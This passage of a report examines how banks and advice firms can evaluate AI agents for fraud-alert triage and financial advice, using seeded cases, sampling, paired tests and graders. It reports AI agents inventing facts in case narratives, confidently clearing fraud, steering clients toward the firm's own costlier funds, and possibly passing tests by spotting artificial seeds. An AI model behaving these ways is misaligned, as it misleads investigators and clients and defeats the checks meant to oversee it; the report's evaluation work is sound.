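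Seeded cases avoid the second problem because the bank knows they are fraudulent. It can replay confirmed frauds from its own history with the names and dates changed, or invent new ones, and count how many the agent closes. But seeded cases cover only the kinds of fraud that somebody has already thought of.

An agent could also pass a seeded test by noticing something artificial about the seeds. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) shows a similar problem in PaySim, a public set of simulated mobile-money payments. The sender's balance changed by exactly the payment amount in 99% of frauds but only 21% of honest payments. A classifier given those balances had an average precision (a measure of how well it ranks frauds above honest payments) of 0.998 out of 1, compared with 0.77 without them.

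Sharma also inserted 40 invented fraud rings, each with five accounts and six fraudulent transfers. The classifier caught 30 of the 39 ring transfers in the test data, and a version that also used links between accounts caught all 39. Transfers from one ring could appear in both the training and test data, so this measures how well the classifier recognizes known rings, not how well it discovers new ones.

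A third check covers activity that never reached the agent. If the monitoring software raises an alert at a score of 10, the bank can have investigators examine a random sample of customers who scored 8 or 9. Finding fraud there suggests that the threshold is too high. This mostly tests the monitoring software, but the agent can cause the fault. If the agent wrongly closes alerts about one type of fraud and the bank retrains the software on those closures, that type will gradually stop raising alerts. Laundering that no rule describes may score zero, and sampling just below the threshold won't find it.

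The bank can also wait and match its closed alerts against later fraud reports, police requests and warnings from other banks. This costs little and uses real crimes. However, it misses unreported crimes, including most laundering, and is prone to hindsight bias, since a customer may have become a victim only after the agent closed the alert.

Finally, the bank can give the agent pairs of cases that differ in one irrelevant fact, such as the customer's name or the order of two equivalent payments. If the disposition changes more often than it does when the agent reruns the same case, that fact is influencing the decision. The bank doesn't need to know the correct disposition to run this test, so an agent that closes every alert would pass. The bank should therefore also change facts that ought to matter. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) removed an important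 piece of evidence and checked whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its reasoning. A language model working alone scored 39% on this test, and their full system scored 76%.

### Estimating how many cases the agent missed

Suppose an agent closes 100,000 alerts, the bank re-reviews 1,000 at random, and the reviewers decide that 2 should have been escalated. The estimate for the whole set is 2 / 1,000 × 100,000 = 200 missed cases. The 95% interval runs from roughly 24 to 720, so the bank can't tell whether the problem is small or serious.

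The reviewers also make mistakes. If seeded tests show that they recognise only 70% of true cases, the estimate rises to 200 / 0.7, or about 286, and the interval becomes roughly 35 to 1,030. False alarms by reviewers pull the other way. If s is the share of true cases they recognise and f the share of harmless ones they wrongly call suspicious, then

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

If s is 70% and f is only 0.1%, the estimate falls to 143. When real cases are this rare, one mistake per thousand reviews can account for half of the findings, so a second investigator should check every apparent miss.

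The bank can get more from the same 1,000 reviews by sampling more heavily where it expects trouble. Say that 10,000 of the closures are risky, because the payee was new or the customer elderly, and that 180 of the 200 missed cases are among them. The other 90,000 closures contain 20. A simple random sample would include only about 100 risky closures. If the bank instead reviews 500 from each group, it scales each group up separately:

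missed cases = Σ (closures in group × misses found / closures reviewed)

Nine misses among the 500 risky alerts reviewed would give an estimate of 10,000 × 9 / 500 = 180 missed cases. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically differs from the true number, falls from about 141 cases to 85. The bank would need about 2,800 reviews to get the same precision from a simple random sample.

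The bank still can't neglect the safer group, because even if it finds no errors in those 500 reviews, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the error rate, which is 540 of the 90,000. It also shouldn't use the agent's own confidence as its only measure of risk, because the agent may have been sure about its worst errors.

Every such estimate describes the past. Deng's proposal is to audit automated decisions at random, wait for the answers, and then add an allowance for how much the risk may have changed since. In simplified form, the agent may keep closing a group of alerts only if

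upper bound on the error rate + (allowed drift per month × average age of the evidence) ≤ the bank's limit

If the upper bound is 0.72% and drift adds 0.1 percentage points a month, the total is 1.02% when the evidence is three months old. If the bank's limit is 1%, people handle the alerts again until the bank has fresher evidence. The bank can't get the drift figure from the data, so somebody has to choose it before looking at the results.

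Deng simulated this on three public datasets of card and cryptocurrency transactions. With no allowance for drift, the audits supported automating 67% to 84% of decisions, and the total review workload, including the audits, was 24% to 46%. Too few audits delayed automation because the evidence built up slowly, while too many eventually used up the staff time automation was meant to save.

### When closing is cheaper than reviewing

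No bank can investigate everything, so it needs a point below which it closes an alert without further work. Let p be the probability that the alert is real fraud, L the loss the bank could still prevent, s the chance that a reviewer recognises real fraud, and c the cost of a review. Closing the alert costs p × L on average. Reviewing it costs c, plus the loss from frauds that the reviewer misses. Closing is cheaper when

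p × L < c + p × (1 − s) × L

which simplifies to

p < c / (s × L)

If a review costs $50, reviewers catch 70% of frauds and each fraud costs $7,600, the threshold is 0.94%. In the example above, 1.8% of the risky closures were missed cases, so the agent should not have closed them by itself. Reviewing all 10,000 risky closures would cost $500,000 and prevent about $960,000 in losses. Reviewing the other 90,000 closures would cost $4.5 million and prevent about $106,000 in losses.

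The answer depends on whose loss counts as L. US rules generally make a bank refund a payment that a thief made from a customer's account, but not one that the thief tricked the customer into making. If the bank expects to bear only $1,900 of the $7,600, its threshold rises to 3.8%, and closing the risky alerts becomes profitable for the bank while the victims bear the rest of the loss. In money laundering, the bank may lose nothing unless a regulator fines it, and the loss falls on the victims of the crimes that produced the money. The bank can use the formula to decide which alerts to examine first, but it still has a duty to act on a well-founded suspicion.

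The formula also leaves out the cost to honest customers. If each review has a 2% chance of wrongly freezing an honest customer's account, and a freeze costs that customer $1,000, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.94% to about 1.3%.

### What studies of triage agents have found

The academic studies so far test agents on public or synthetic data. Sharma gave an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model, 60 payments that a classifier had found hard to judge, half of them fraudulent. The agent could look up the payment, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the linked accounts, and similar past cases. It judged 39 payments correctly (65.0%), whereas following the classifier's score alone would have given 43 correct answers (71.7%).

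The classifier and the agent disagreed eight times. Each time, the classifier indicated fraud and the agent cleared the payment, and six of the eight payments were fraudulent. Eight disagreements are too few to show that the agent is worse in general. The agent gave a coherent rationale even when it was wrong, and it never used its option to escalate. In one case, $411,567 in the simulation's currency went to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent cleared the payment because the closest past example in its reference set was an honest one.

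Torres and colleagues tested several methods mainly on SynthAML10, a set of 20,000 synthetic laundering alerts generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's data. They don't name the language models they used.

| Method | Escalations that were right | Suspicious alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 18% | 22% |
| Graph neural network, which uses links between accounts | 46% | 29% |
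| Language model alone | 31% | 40% |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 49% | 27% |
| The same, with checks that alter the evidence | 53% | 25% |

The full system raised far fewer false alarms than the rules but missed slightly more of the suspicious alerts. A bank that looked only at the first column would overlook the increase in missed alerts.

In *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on a current model, GPT-6 Astra, traced stolen cryptocurrency across 24 real incidents and 5.05 million transfers. On average, 80.8% of the transfers it submitted matched the benchmark's labels, and its searches found 84.7% of the relevant ones. The labels come from two earlier tracing studies, so the agent would lose marks for a real link that those studies had missed. Every task starts from a known theft, so the results indicate how well an agent follows stolen money, but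 not how often it would wrongly close an alert.

Companies' own figures are more favourable. Tan and colleagues, two of whom worked at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase during the research, replayed nine weeks of real payments from a production system. A language model that saw only the current payment did much worse than a conventional fraud model. When it also saw the customer's recent payments and used rules learned from past mistakes, the best version caught 12.3 percentage points more of the fraud than the conventional model, and 8.1 points more than one that engineers regularly retrained. That version used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is no longer current.

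Tan and colleagues publish only differences in detection rates, not the rates themselves, so readers can't calculate how many frauds the system missed. They report that it blocked 6.08% of the 16,140 payments, or about 980. Only 813 payments were fraudulent, so at least 168 of the blocks were wrong. The sample included all the confirmed fraud but only some of the honest payments, so a larger share of the blocks would be wrong in normal traffic. Another design, in which the model kept free-text notes on its past mistakes, blocked up to 41% of payments.

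*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on one month of live use of a system that looks for money mules, people who pass on criminal money through their own accounts. The share of alerts that its three analysts judged worthwhile rose from 61% to over 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. That implies roughly 270 worthwhile alerts a month, up from 130. But the analysts read the language model's narrative before giving their verdicts, so a persuasive narrative could have raised the share they judged worthwhile. That share also doesn't measure how many mules the system missed.

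*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 studies of language models in fraud work up to May 2026. None reported the cost of a decision in dollars, and none tested calibration, such as whether a tenth of the cases rated at 10% turn out to be fraud. Without calibration, a bank can't put the model's probability into the threshold formula. One of the most detailed studies, *FAA Framework* (2025), covered 500 card-fraud investigations, but according to Gabani it mainly assessed whether the agents found relevant evidence and reasoned consistently.

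### Invented facts in case narratives

An agent that drafts a suspicious-activity report can make errors that no disposition score would reveal. It might correctly escalate the 79-year-old's alert but write that she told the branch she had never met the payee, when nobody had spoken to her. Police may rely on that sentence, and because the report is confidential, she can't correct it.

Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Investigator AI*, gave raw case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, both now several generations old. In complex cases the models invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add anything, and correcting the draft reports took as much time as the models had saved. The paper cites hallucination rates above 20–30% from other research, but the researchers did not measure the rate in these reports.

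Naik and colleagues then built a system in which separate agents identify the type of crime, write the draft and check it. Six investigators at a global fintech company rated the drafts 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The paper misreads the second rating as "around 61%" of time saved because 3.06 is 61% of 5. By that method, the lowest possible rating would count as a 20% saving. Nobody timed the investigators, and the ratings don't measure how many invented facts remained in the drafts.

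Torres and colleagues did measure such errors. When the language model worked alone, 38% of its citations were to evidence that did not exist, and 14% of its references to bank policy were invented. In the full system, both rates fell to 2%. But 12% of the full system's sentences, or two or three in a narrative of 20, still contained details that the cited evidence did not support.

Software can find many of these errors by comparing each amount, date and name with the record, but it can't easily find a fact that the agent left out. Every sentence in a narrative may be true even though it omits that the payee sent the money to a crypto exchange within minutes. To catch such an omission, a reviewer has to examine the evidence and write down what matters before reading the draft.

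### Accounts that banks restrict by mistake

A bank that checks only for missed cases will push its agent to escalate too many alerts, and some of those escalations will end in frozen accounts. In July 2022, US regulators fined Bank of America $225 million over its handling of unemployment benefits it paid on prepaid cards during the pandemic. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with an automated fraud filter, which froze the accounts of people who depended on the benefits.

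The bank should therefore re-review a random sample of restrictions as well as closures, and record how long each wrongful restriction lasted. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers who speak little English or have no time to wait on the phone are less likely to complain, and some of them are among the people the bank harms most.

Errors can also fall unequally on different groups, even when the agent seems to treat them alike. Let p be the share of fraudsters in a group, d the share of them whose accounts the bank restricts, and v the share of restrictions that are right. The share of innocent customers it restricts is then

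p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × d

Suppose d is 80% and v is 20% in two groups, but 2% of the first group and 1% of the second are fraudsters. The bank then restricts 6.5% of the innocent customers in the first group and 3.2% in the second. Whenever fraud rates differ between groups, an imperfect system can't equalise both the accuracy of its accusations and its error rates, as Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017).

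The bank has to decide which inequality is worse. Selective labels make it hard even to measure p. If analysts used to investigate recent immigrants more often, the records will contain more confirmed fraud by immigrants whether or not they committed more of it. Paired cases that differ only in the customer's name can show whether the agent reacts to the name, but not whether it penalises something many immigrants share, such as regular transfers abroad.

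### Whether an agent need only beat people

Human investigators also miss fraud and freeze the wrong accounts. Supporters of triage agents can reasonably argue that an agent only has to do better than people do now, because some customers will lose money if a bank keeps its present process while it waits for a near-perfect agent.

To apply this standard, the bank has to know how well people do now, but it can't see the errors that the same missing labels hide. Past case files don't allow a fair comparison either. As *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes, a human decision-maker may have acted on information that the records omit, such as hesitation in a customer's voice.

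A fairer method is to assign new alerts to the agent or to analysts at random, then have reviewers judge both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. This takes a lot of work when misses are rare. The bank would need about 39,000 re-reviews on each side to have an 80% chance of telling a miss rate of 0.2% from one of 0.3%. With seeded cases, about 290 on each side would be enough to distinguish an agent that catches 80% of them from analysts who catch 70%, but the result would apply only to the kinds of fraud that were seeded.

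Better average performance is not enough to justify letting an agent close alerts. Copies of one agent share the same blind spots, so a criminal who finds one can exploit it repeatedly until the bank notices. A criminal can't be as sure of getting past analysts, because they don't all miss the same things. An agent could also miss less fraud overall but more of the fraud against elderly customers. The bank should therefore compare the agent with its analysts separately for each important type of fraud and group of customers, and repeat the comparison as criminals adapt.

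The present process may also be the wrong thing to compare the agent with. In Sharma's test, following the classifier's score did at least as well as the agent and required no investigation. A bank could also have the agent collect the evidence and leave the decision to an analyst. If that catches more fraud at an acceptable cost, the agent's advantage over an analyst working alone is a weak reason to let it close alerts.

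## Financial advice: judging quality when results come late

Victims of payment fraud often report it within months. A client who follows poor investment advice may not feel the effect for twenty years, and by then she may not connect it with the advice. A firm that wants to know sooner whether its agent gives good advice needs standards it can apply on the day of the recommendation.

Good financial advice meets four standards: factual accuracy, suitability for the client, freedom from conflicts of interest, and an outcome that leaves her better off than she would otherwise have been. Advice can meet some and fail others. An agent may describe a share fund accurately but recommend it to a client who needs her money in six months. It may recommend a suitable bond fund that earns the firm money when an identical fund that earns the firm nothing costs half as much. It may choose the right fund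 but wrongly tell her that she can withdraw without paying tax. Advice that meets the first three standards can still lose money, and unsuitable advice, such as putting everything into one company, can produce a large gain.

The law concentrates on suitability and conflicts of interest. In the US, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to have a reasonable basis to believe a recommendation is in the client's best interest, and forbids the broker from putting its own interests first. Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty. The EU's MiFID II directive requires a firm to ask about a client's knowledge, experience, finances, ability to bear losses, goals and risk tolerance, and to recommend only what suits that client. UK rules contain a similar test, and since 2023 the Consumer Duty has also required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for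 retail customers. None of these laws requires a firm to guarantee a return.

### Why clients can't judge the advice themselves

In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for goods and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. A driver who pays for new brakes can tell that the car now stops, but not whether the old brakes needed replacing. Financial advice is similar, because a client who retires with $400,000 doesn't know what she would have had with different advice.

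Clients also seldom try to check the advice they receive. NMG Consulting's research for the FCA, the UK conduct regulator, found that people with an adviser tend to rely on intuition and accept recommendations with little validation. This also weakens competition. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the economist Antoinette Schoar warned that honest advisers may struggle to compete when many consumers know little about finance, because less scrupulous ones can attract clients with exaggerated claims.

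An advice agent can make the problem worse because it writes fluently whether or not it is right, so high client satisfaction scores are weak evidence that its advice is good.

### Why returns verify so little

Suppose bad advice costs a client one percentage point of return a year, about the loss that ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) attributes to advisers' conflicts of interest. After 30 years, $100,000 would grow to $432,000 at 5% a year, compared with $574,000 at 6%.

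To detect the loss from her returns, a reviewer would compare her portfolio with a benchmark, such as a cheap fund with the same level of risk. In some years the portfolio will beat the benchmark by luck, and in others it will lag by much more than a point. If these yearly deviations are independent and have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average over n years has a standard error of 5/√n. The one-point loss is significant at the 5% level once it reaches 1.96 standard errors:

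n = (1.96 × 5 / 1)² ≈ 96 years

Even then, the reviewer has only about a 50% chance of detecting the loss, because the measured average will fall below one point half the time by chance. She would need 196 years for an 80% chance. The firm would also have replaced the agent's model many times by then, so the record would cover dozens of different agents.

A firm with thousands of clients might hope to pool their returns. This works well only if their deviations from the benchmark are unrelated, and clients of the same agent tend to hold similar investments. If ρ is the correlation between any two clients' deviations and the firm pools N clients, the time it needs is

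years = 96 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

With 1,000 clients and no correlation, about five weeks of data would be enough. With a correlation of 0.1, the firm needs almost ten years of data, and with 0.9 it needs 86 years. Adding clients barely helps at that point, because when the funds the agent recommends most often do badly, all the clients do badly.

Evidence suggests that AI models build quite similar portfolios for different clients. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) had four OpenAI models build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients from the same 20 products. They measured the overlap between two clients' portfolios from 0 (no shared holdings) to 1 (identical portfolios). GPT-5.4's average overlap was 0.36, or 0.43 when it had to search the web first. These numbers understate how closely the portfolios would move together, since different share funds usually rise and fall at the same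 time.

A reviewer can see some of the cost much sooner. If the client loses a percentage point a year because her fund charges 1.1% and a nearly identical one charges 0.1%, the reviewer can find the difference in the funds' documents on the day of the recommendation. The reviewer needs returns only to judge the part of the advice that depends on the agent's skill in picking investments.

### Audits of human advisers

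Regulators and researchers faced the same difficulty with human advisers, and mostly responded by judging the advice itself. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to pose as clients of financial advisers. The auditors presented different starting portfolios. In one, the client had chased recent high returns, a mistake that earns advisers fees if it leads to more trading. Others ran against the advisers' interests, such as a portfolio of very cheap index funds, which follow a market.

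Because the researchers had chosen the portfolios, they knew which ones needed correcting. The advisers often failed to correct mistakes and reinforced those that suited their own interests. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) used real clients in its *Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012). Participants aged 50 to 68 found their own advisers in 2011 and gave ASIC the advice they received. ASIC's analysts graded 64 examples from 36 licensed firms, using benchmarks they had developed with a 12-person expert group. They rated 3% of the examples good (two of the 64), 58% adequate and 39% poor. With so few cases, the true share of poor advice could be anywhere from 28% to 51%, even if the sample was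 representative.

The faults ASIC found would be easy to look for in an agent's record. Advisers did not fully investigate the client's circumstances, left out important subjects such as her debts, or recommended switching products without disclosing what she would lose. About 44% of the written advice did not consider how long the client's money would last in retirement.

Clients judged the same advice very differently from ASIC's assessors. According to InvestSMART, 86% of clients rated it good and 81% said they trusted it "a lot". ASIC's announcement gives one grade for each example and no figure for how often the assessors disagreed with each other, so it is hard to know how many "adequate" cases another panel would have called poor.

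The standard also affects the result, because advice can comply with the law and still be mediocre. In an earlier exercise, ASIC staff assessed advice about pension savings for legal compliance only. Kelly (2006), in *Shadow shopper*, reports that 16% of 306 examples failed. The share of poor advice was higher in 2011, but the samples differ, so the increase does not measure how much stricter the later standard was.

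The FCA judged that mystery shoppers at UK banks received good advice in about three-quarters of visits and unsuitable advice in 11%. In another 15%, the adviser had asked too few questions for reviewers to tell whether the advice was suitable. Reviewers also can't tell whether an AI agent's advice is suitable if the agent doesn't ask when the client needs her money.

Advisers can give bad advice because they believe in it, not only because of conflicts of interest. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the personal portfolios of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. The advisers mostly invested as they advised. They traded often, chased returns, preferred expensive funds and diversified too little, and their net returns of −3% a year were similar to their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry,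 when they no longer had clients to impress. An earlier draft by the same researchers, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), found that advisers also sometimes made trades that served only themselves, but that differences in beliefs explained most of the variation in what advisers earned.

Removing the firm's incentives would not remove any mistaken beliefs an AI agent has, because the model learned from text that includes a lot of conventional and sometimes expensive advice.

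### Testing chatbots on money questions

The largest recent test of factual accuracy comes from Saturn, a UK company that sells tools to financial advisers and so has an interest in the result. According to Mint's *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*, Saturn had an experienced paraplanner (someone who prepares the research behind an adviser's recommendations) test 18 models in July 2026. Each model answered 121 UK money questions five times. An answer passed only if it included everything a qualified adviser would consider essential, including deadlines and warnings.

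The 17 current models passed 43% of the time overall, 54% on simple questions and 12% on harder ones with several steps. Paid models passed about 51% of the time and free ones 37%. Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reports that Claude Opus 5 had the best result, at 61%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the worst among free models, at 18%. Anthropic has since released successors to both.

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) has a headline that goes further than the test supports, because the test also counted incomplete answers as failures. If a question has eight essential points and a model has an independent 90% chance of including each one, it passes only 0.9⁸, or 43%, of the time. A human adviser answering without notes might also fail. The strict standard is still useful because one missing warning can be costly, but a 57% failure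 rate would not mean that 57% of answers contained a false statement.

Many of the errors were serious. One model invented a rule that a graduate's student loan repayments stop if she leaves the UK permanently. Another ranked debts by interest rate without mentioning that unpaid rent or council tax can have worse consequences than high-interest credit card debt. Some pension advice would have exposed the client to a tax charge of up to £17,500. The answers rarely indicated uncertainty, so the wrong ones read much like the right ones.

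*Can AI answer your money questions?*, from the UK consumer organisation Which?, describes an easier test. Its researchers put 15 common questions to the free versions of five tools and scored each answer out of 20 for accuracy, honesty, relevance, clarity and ethical responsibility. Gemini scored 68% overall, Copilot 66%, Google's AI Overviews 63%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity 60% each. The tools did best on simple questions whose answers were easy to find online.

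Adding up the points makes the total hard to interpret. An answer could score 80 out of 100 with no points for accuracy if it did well on everything else. Perplexity scored 68% for clarity and 58% for accuracy. For advice, some faults should fail an answer however well it does otherwise. The firm should choose those faults before it sees any scores.

Rankings also vary between tests. ChatGPT, joint last in the Which? test, came first with 82 out of 100 in a test by the comparison site PsyFi Money, according to Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance*. In that test, Claude wrongly told a beginner that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance was registered with the UK regulator. The questions, criteria and model versions all differed, so a firm can't use these rankings to choose a model for its own clients.

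### Whether the recommendation fits the client

Chatbot tests are a poor measure of suitability, because most of their questions have the same answer for every client. Suitability is also hard to score, since reasonable advisers can disagree about how much of a client's savings belongs in shares. Ross and Lo avoid this problem by checking which facts about the client influence the portfolio. Even if advisers disagree about the right portfolio, it should depend on more than one of these facts.

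The researchers fitted simpler statistical models that predicted each portfolio from the client's age, income, time horizon, risk tolerance and other details. Across most of the OpenAI models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight, and income had little influence. GPT-4o relied on it more than the GPT-5.4 models did. OpenAI has since replaced all of these as its leading models, but newer ones from several companies also respond strongly to stated risk tolerance.

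Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, tested seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 800 households from a US survey that had asked the same people the same question about financial risk in 2007 and 2009. They gave each model the household's 2007 details twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

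People's answers are not stable enough to be relied on so heavily. In the full panel, 41% gave a different answer after two years. Some had probably changed their minds during the 2008 financial crisis, but a second group was retested after six months without a crisis, and about a third of them changed their answers by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10.

In some models' recommendations, the client's risk rating overrides everything else. When Bakshi and colleagues described 100 clients with a risk rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of them, whatever their age, wealth or time horizon. Bakshi and colleagues also cite a comparison by Rumpf and colleagues in which a language model responded to declared risk tolerance about three times as strongly as human advisers did. Human advisers may give clients' risk tolerance too little weight. *Retail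 Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) found that which adviser a Canadian client had explained considerably more of her portfolio's risk than her age, time horizon, risk tolerance and financial sophistication did.

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues compared AI advice with life-cycle theory, which describes how people should save and invest as they age. They asked 1,000 US adults to write their own requests for advice, then simulated people who followed GPT-5.2's answers every year. Almost all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They held diversified funds and reduced their share of stocks after 45, which is closer to the theory than what most of the respondents did.

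The advice was worse when circumstances changed. After a job loss, the model recommended sharp spending cuts even to people with enough savings to avoid them. It also let portfolios drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. GPT-5.2 is no longer current, but the newer GPT-5.6 Terra produced similar results.

### Language models as graders

A firm can't have an experienced adviser read every recommendation, so it may ask a second language model to grade them. A rubric helps by replacing "is this suitable?" with narrower questions, such as whether the agent asked when the client needs the money, whether she can withdraw it by then, and whether the stated charge is correct. Software can check the charge against the fund's documents.

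Ross and Lo used two models from other companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare the written reasons for recommendations made with and without web search. They measured the judges' agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges would agree 50% of the time by chance and actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.5. The two models averaged κ values between 0.44 and 0.58, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

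Two models that judge recommendations can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Suppose experts find 100 unsuitable recommendations, and each model misses 30 of them. If the models' errors are independent, both will miss about 9 of the same recommendations. If both models approve any recommendation that quotes many numbers, they may miss the same 30, and these shared errors would make them agree more often.

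In Ross and Lo's results, the judges thought web search made the reasons GPT-5.4 gave more relevant to the client in 37% of comparisons and less relevant in about 3%, with ties in the rest. But web search also made the recommendations less personal, because different clients' portfolios became more alike. A grader who reads one client's case at a time cannot notice this.

It is better to compare the model with human experts. The firm could have two experienced advisers separately grade the same 200 recommendations, some with planted faults. It could then take the recommendations that both advisers call unsuitable and count how many the model also catches. If the advisers often disagree, the rubric is too vague, and the model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that it grades well.

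### Changing one fact about the client

Paired tests can show whether a fraud agent reacts to a customer's name. They are even more useful for advice because they don't require a single correct portfolio to compare against. The firm picks one fact about a client, decides whether changing it should change the recommendation, and then runs the agent with and without the change.

Take a 42-year-old woman who earns $80,000, has no debts and keeps six months' expenses in an insured account. She has $20,000 to invest until she retires at 67. The agent recommends putting 80% in a global share fund and 20% in a bond fund.

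| Change | Expected recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She owes $8,000 on a credit card at 24% | Pay off the card first | This saves $1,920 a year in interest with no risk |
| She owes $8,000 on a student loan at 2% | Little or no change | The loan is cheap and she can afford the payments |
| She needs the $20,000 for a house in 18 months | An insured deposit | Shares could fall and not recover in time |
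| She is a man | No change | Gender affects neither the horizon nor the loss the client can bear |
| The same facts appear in a different order | No change | Nothing about the client is different |

An agent can fail the test in either direction. One that gives everyone the same portfolio passes the last two rows but fails the first and third. The firm should also decide doubtful cases beforehand. For instance, a client's sex does not matter here, but it could matter to a plan for spending retirement savings, because women live longer on average.

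As with fraud alerts, the firm has to run each version several times. If the recommended share of stocks varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the difference between the two versions' averages after 50 runs each has a standard error of 4 × √(2/50), or 0.8 points. A gap of more than about 1.6 points between the average recommendations for the man and the woman is unlikely to be due to chance. The firm should repeat this with many different clients, since the agent might treat men and women alike at age 42 but differently at 60.

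Choukhmane and colleagues ran a test of this kind on real people's prompts. They took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added a label such as "I am a man" at random. GPT-5.2 recommended investing more in diversified share funds when the label was male. This effect accounted for about a third of the gap between the advice men and women received, and differences in what they wrote accounted for the rest. Race labels made almost no difference.

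A paired test finds only the part due to the label. The rest is harder to judge, because women may write more cautious prompts when they want less risk or when they are less confident about investing. An agent that asked about this before recommending anything could tell the two apart. The firm should also test the agent with a client who doesn't mention risk, since the agent must then assume a risk preference. For this reason, *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) treats a model's default investor profile as something to measure.

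The client's stated tolerance for risk should change the recommendation, but it is less obvious by how much. Bakshi and colleagues borrow a method from psychological testing. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's first and second answers, and R² the share of the variation in answers that her age, income and other facts predict. The weight to put on the unpredicted part of her answer is

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

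In the US panel, ρ is 0.47 and R² is 0.21, so λ is 0.33. If her circumstances suggest a 2 on the four-level scale and she answers 3, the best estimate of her attitude is about 2.33. Discounting answers this way would shrink the swings in advice by a factor of 2.4 to 3.3. The calculation treats every change of answer as noise, so the discount is too large if some people really changed their minds.

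It also allows the firm to overrule what a client says about herself. When the researchers told the models that the risk answer was unreliable, the models recommended 22% stocks instead of 4% to clients who were unwilling to take any risk. A follow-up question worked better, and it leaves the decision with the client. In a scripted test, one clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client then corrected her answer, and the advice still changed when she confirmed a new one. Real clients may answer less clearly than scripted ones.

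### Steering that one recommendation can't reveal

Suppose a firm sells its own global share fund, which charges 0.6% a year, and an outside fund that tracks the same index for 0.1%. The agent recommends the firm's fund to a client with $50,000, citing its long record and good customer service. Both claims may be true, and the fund suits her. She pays $250 more a year than she needs to, but a reviewer who reads only her file sees a reasonable choice.

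Now suppose the agent recommends the house fund to 620 of 1,000 clients who could equally well have held either. If it ignored who owned each fund and what each charged, we would expect it to recommend the house fund to about 500, with a standard error of 16. An excess of 120 is far too large to be chance. The excess costs those 120 clients a total of $30,000 a year if each has $50,000 to invest. Since the outside fund is cheaper, a careful agent would recommend the house fund to far fewer than 500.

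The count alone doesn't prove that ownership caused the difference. The firm can test this by swapping the owners' names on the two funds while keeping the charges and other facts the same. If the recommendations change with the names, the agent is steering. A reviewer can also compare the reasons the agent gives. An agent that mentions low charges only when the house fund is cheaper, and a long record only when the house fund is older, gives a good reason every time but applies no consistent standard.

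Neither check works if the firm has already removed the outside fund from the agent's list. The agent may then pick the best of 30 expensive funds. To detect the omission, the reviewer has to compare the list with what clients could buy elsewhere.

Comparisons across clients have worked for other problems. *Measuring Financial Advice* (2021) compared the risk that one Canadian adviser's 670 clients had said they would accept with the risk in their portfolios. Most held less risk than their profiles allowed. Any one of those portfolios might have had a good explanation, but the adviser's firm should look into the overall pattern.

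Disclosing conflicts of interest, a common remedy, does little here. *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships* (2022) reproduces US wording in which the firm tells the client that it can make extra money by selling her funds that a related company manages. The client learns that the firm has an incentive, but not whether it affected the recommendation she received. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) notes that the UK and the Netherlands went further and banned commissions for some kinds of adviser. A ban on commissions from outside companies still leaves a firm with a reason to prefer its own funds.

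### When a careful process leads to bad advice

Returns take a long time to show whether advice was good, so it makes sense to judge an agent mainly by its process: what it asked, which products it compared, and whether its reasons follow from the client's answers. This evidence is available the same day. Judging the process is also fairer, because market crashes and booms don't affect the assessment.

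A file can be complete and the advice still bad. An agent can ask every required question, record every answer, and then recommend an expensive fund with a well-written justification. The Canadian advisers who put their own money into the same poor strategies could presumably have documented their reasoning in good faith. If reviewers reward documentation, firms will also train their agents to produce more of it.

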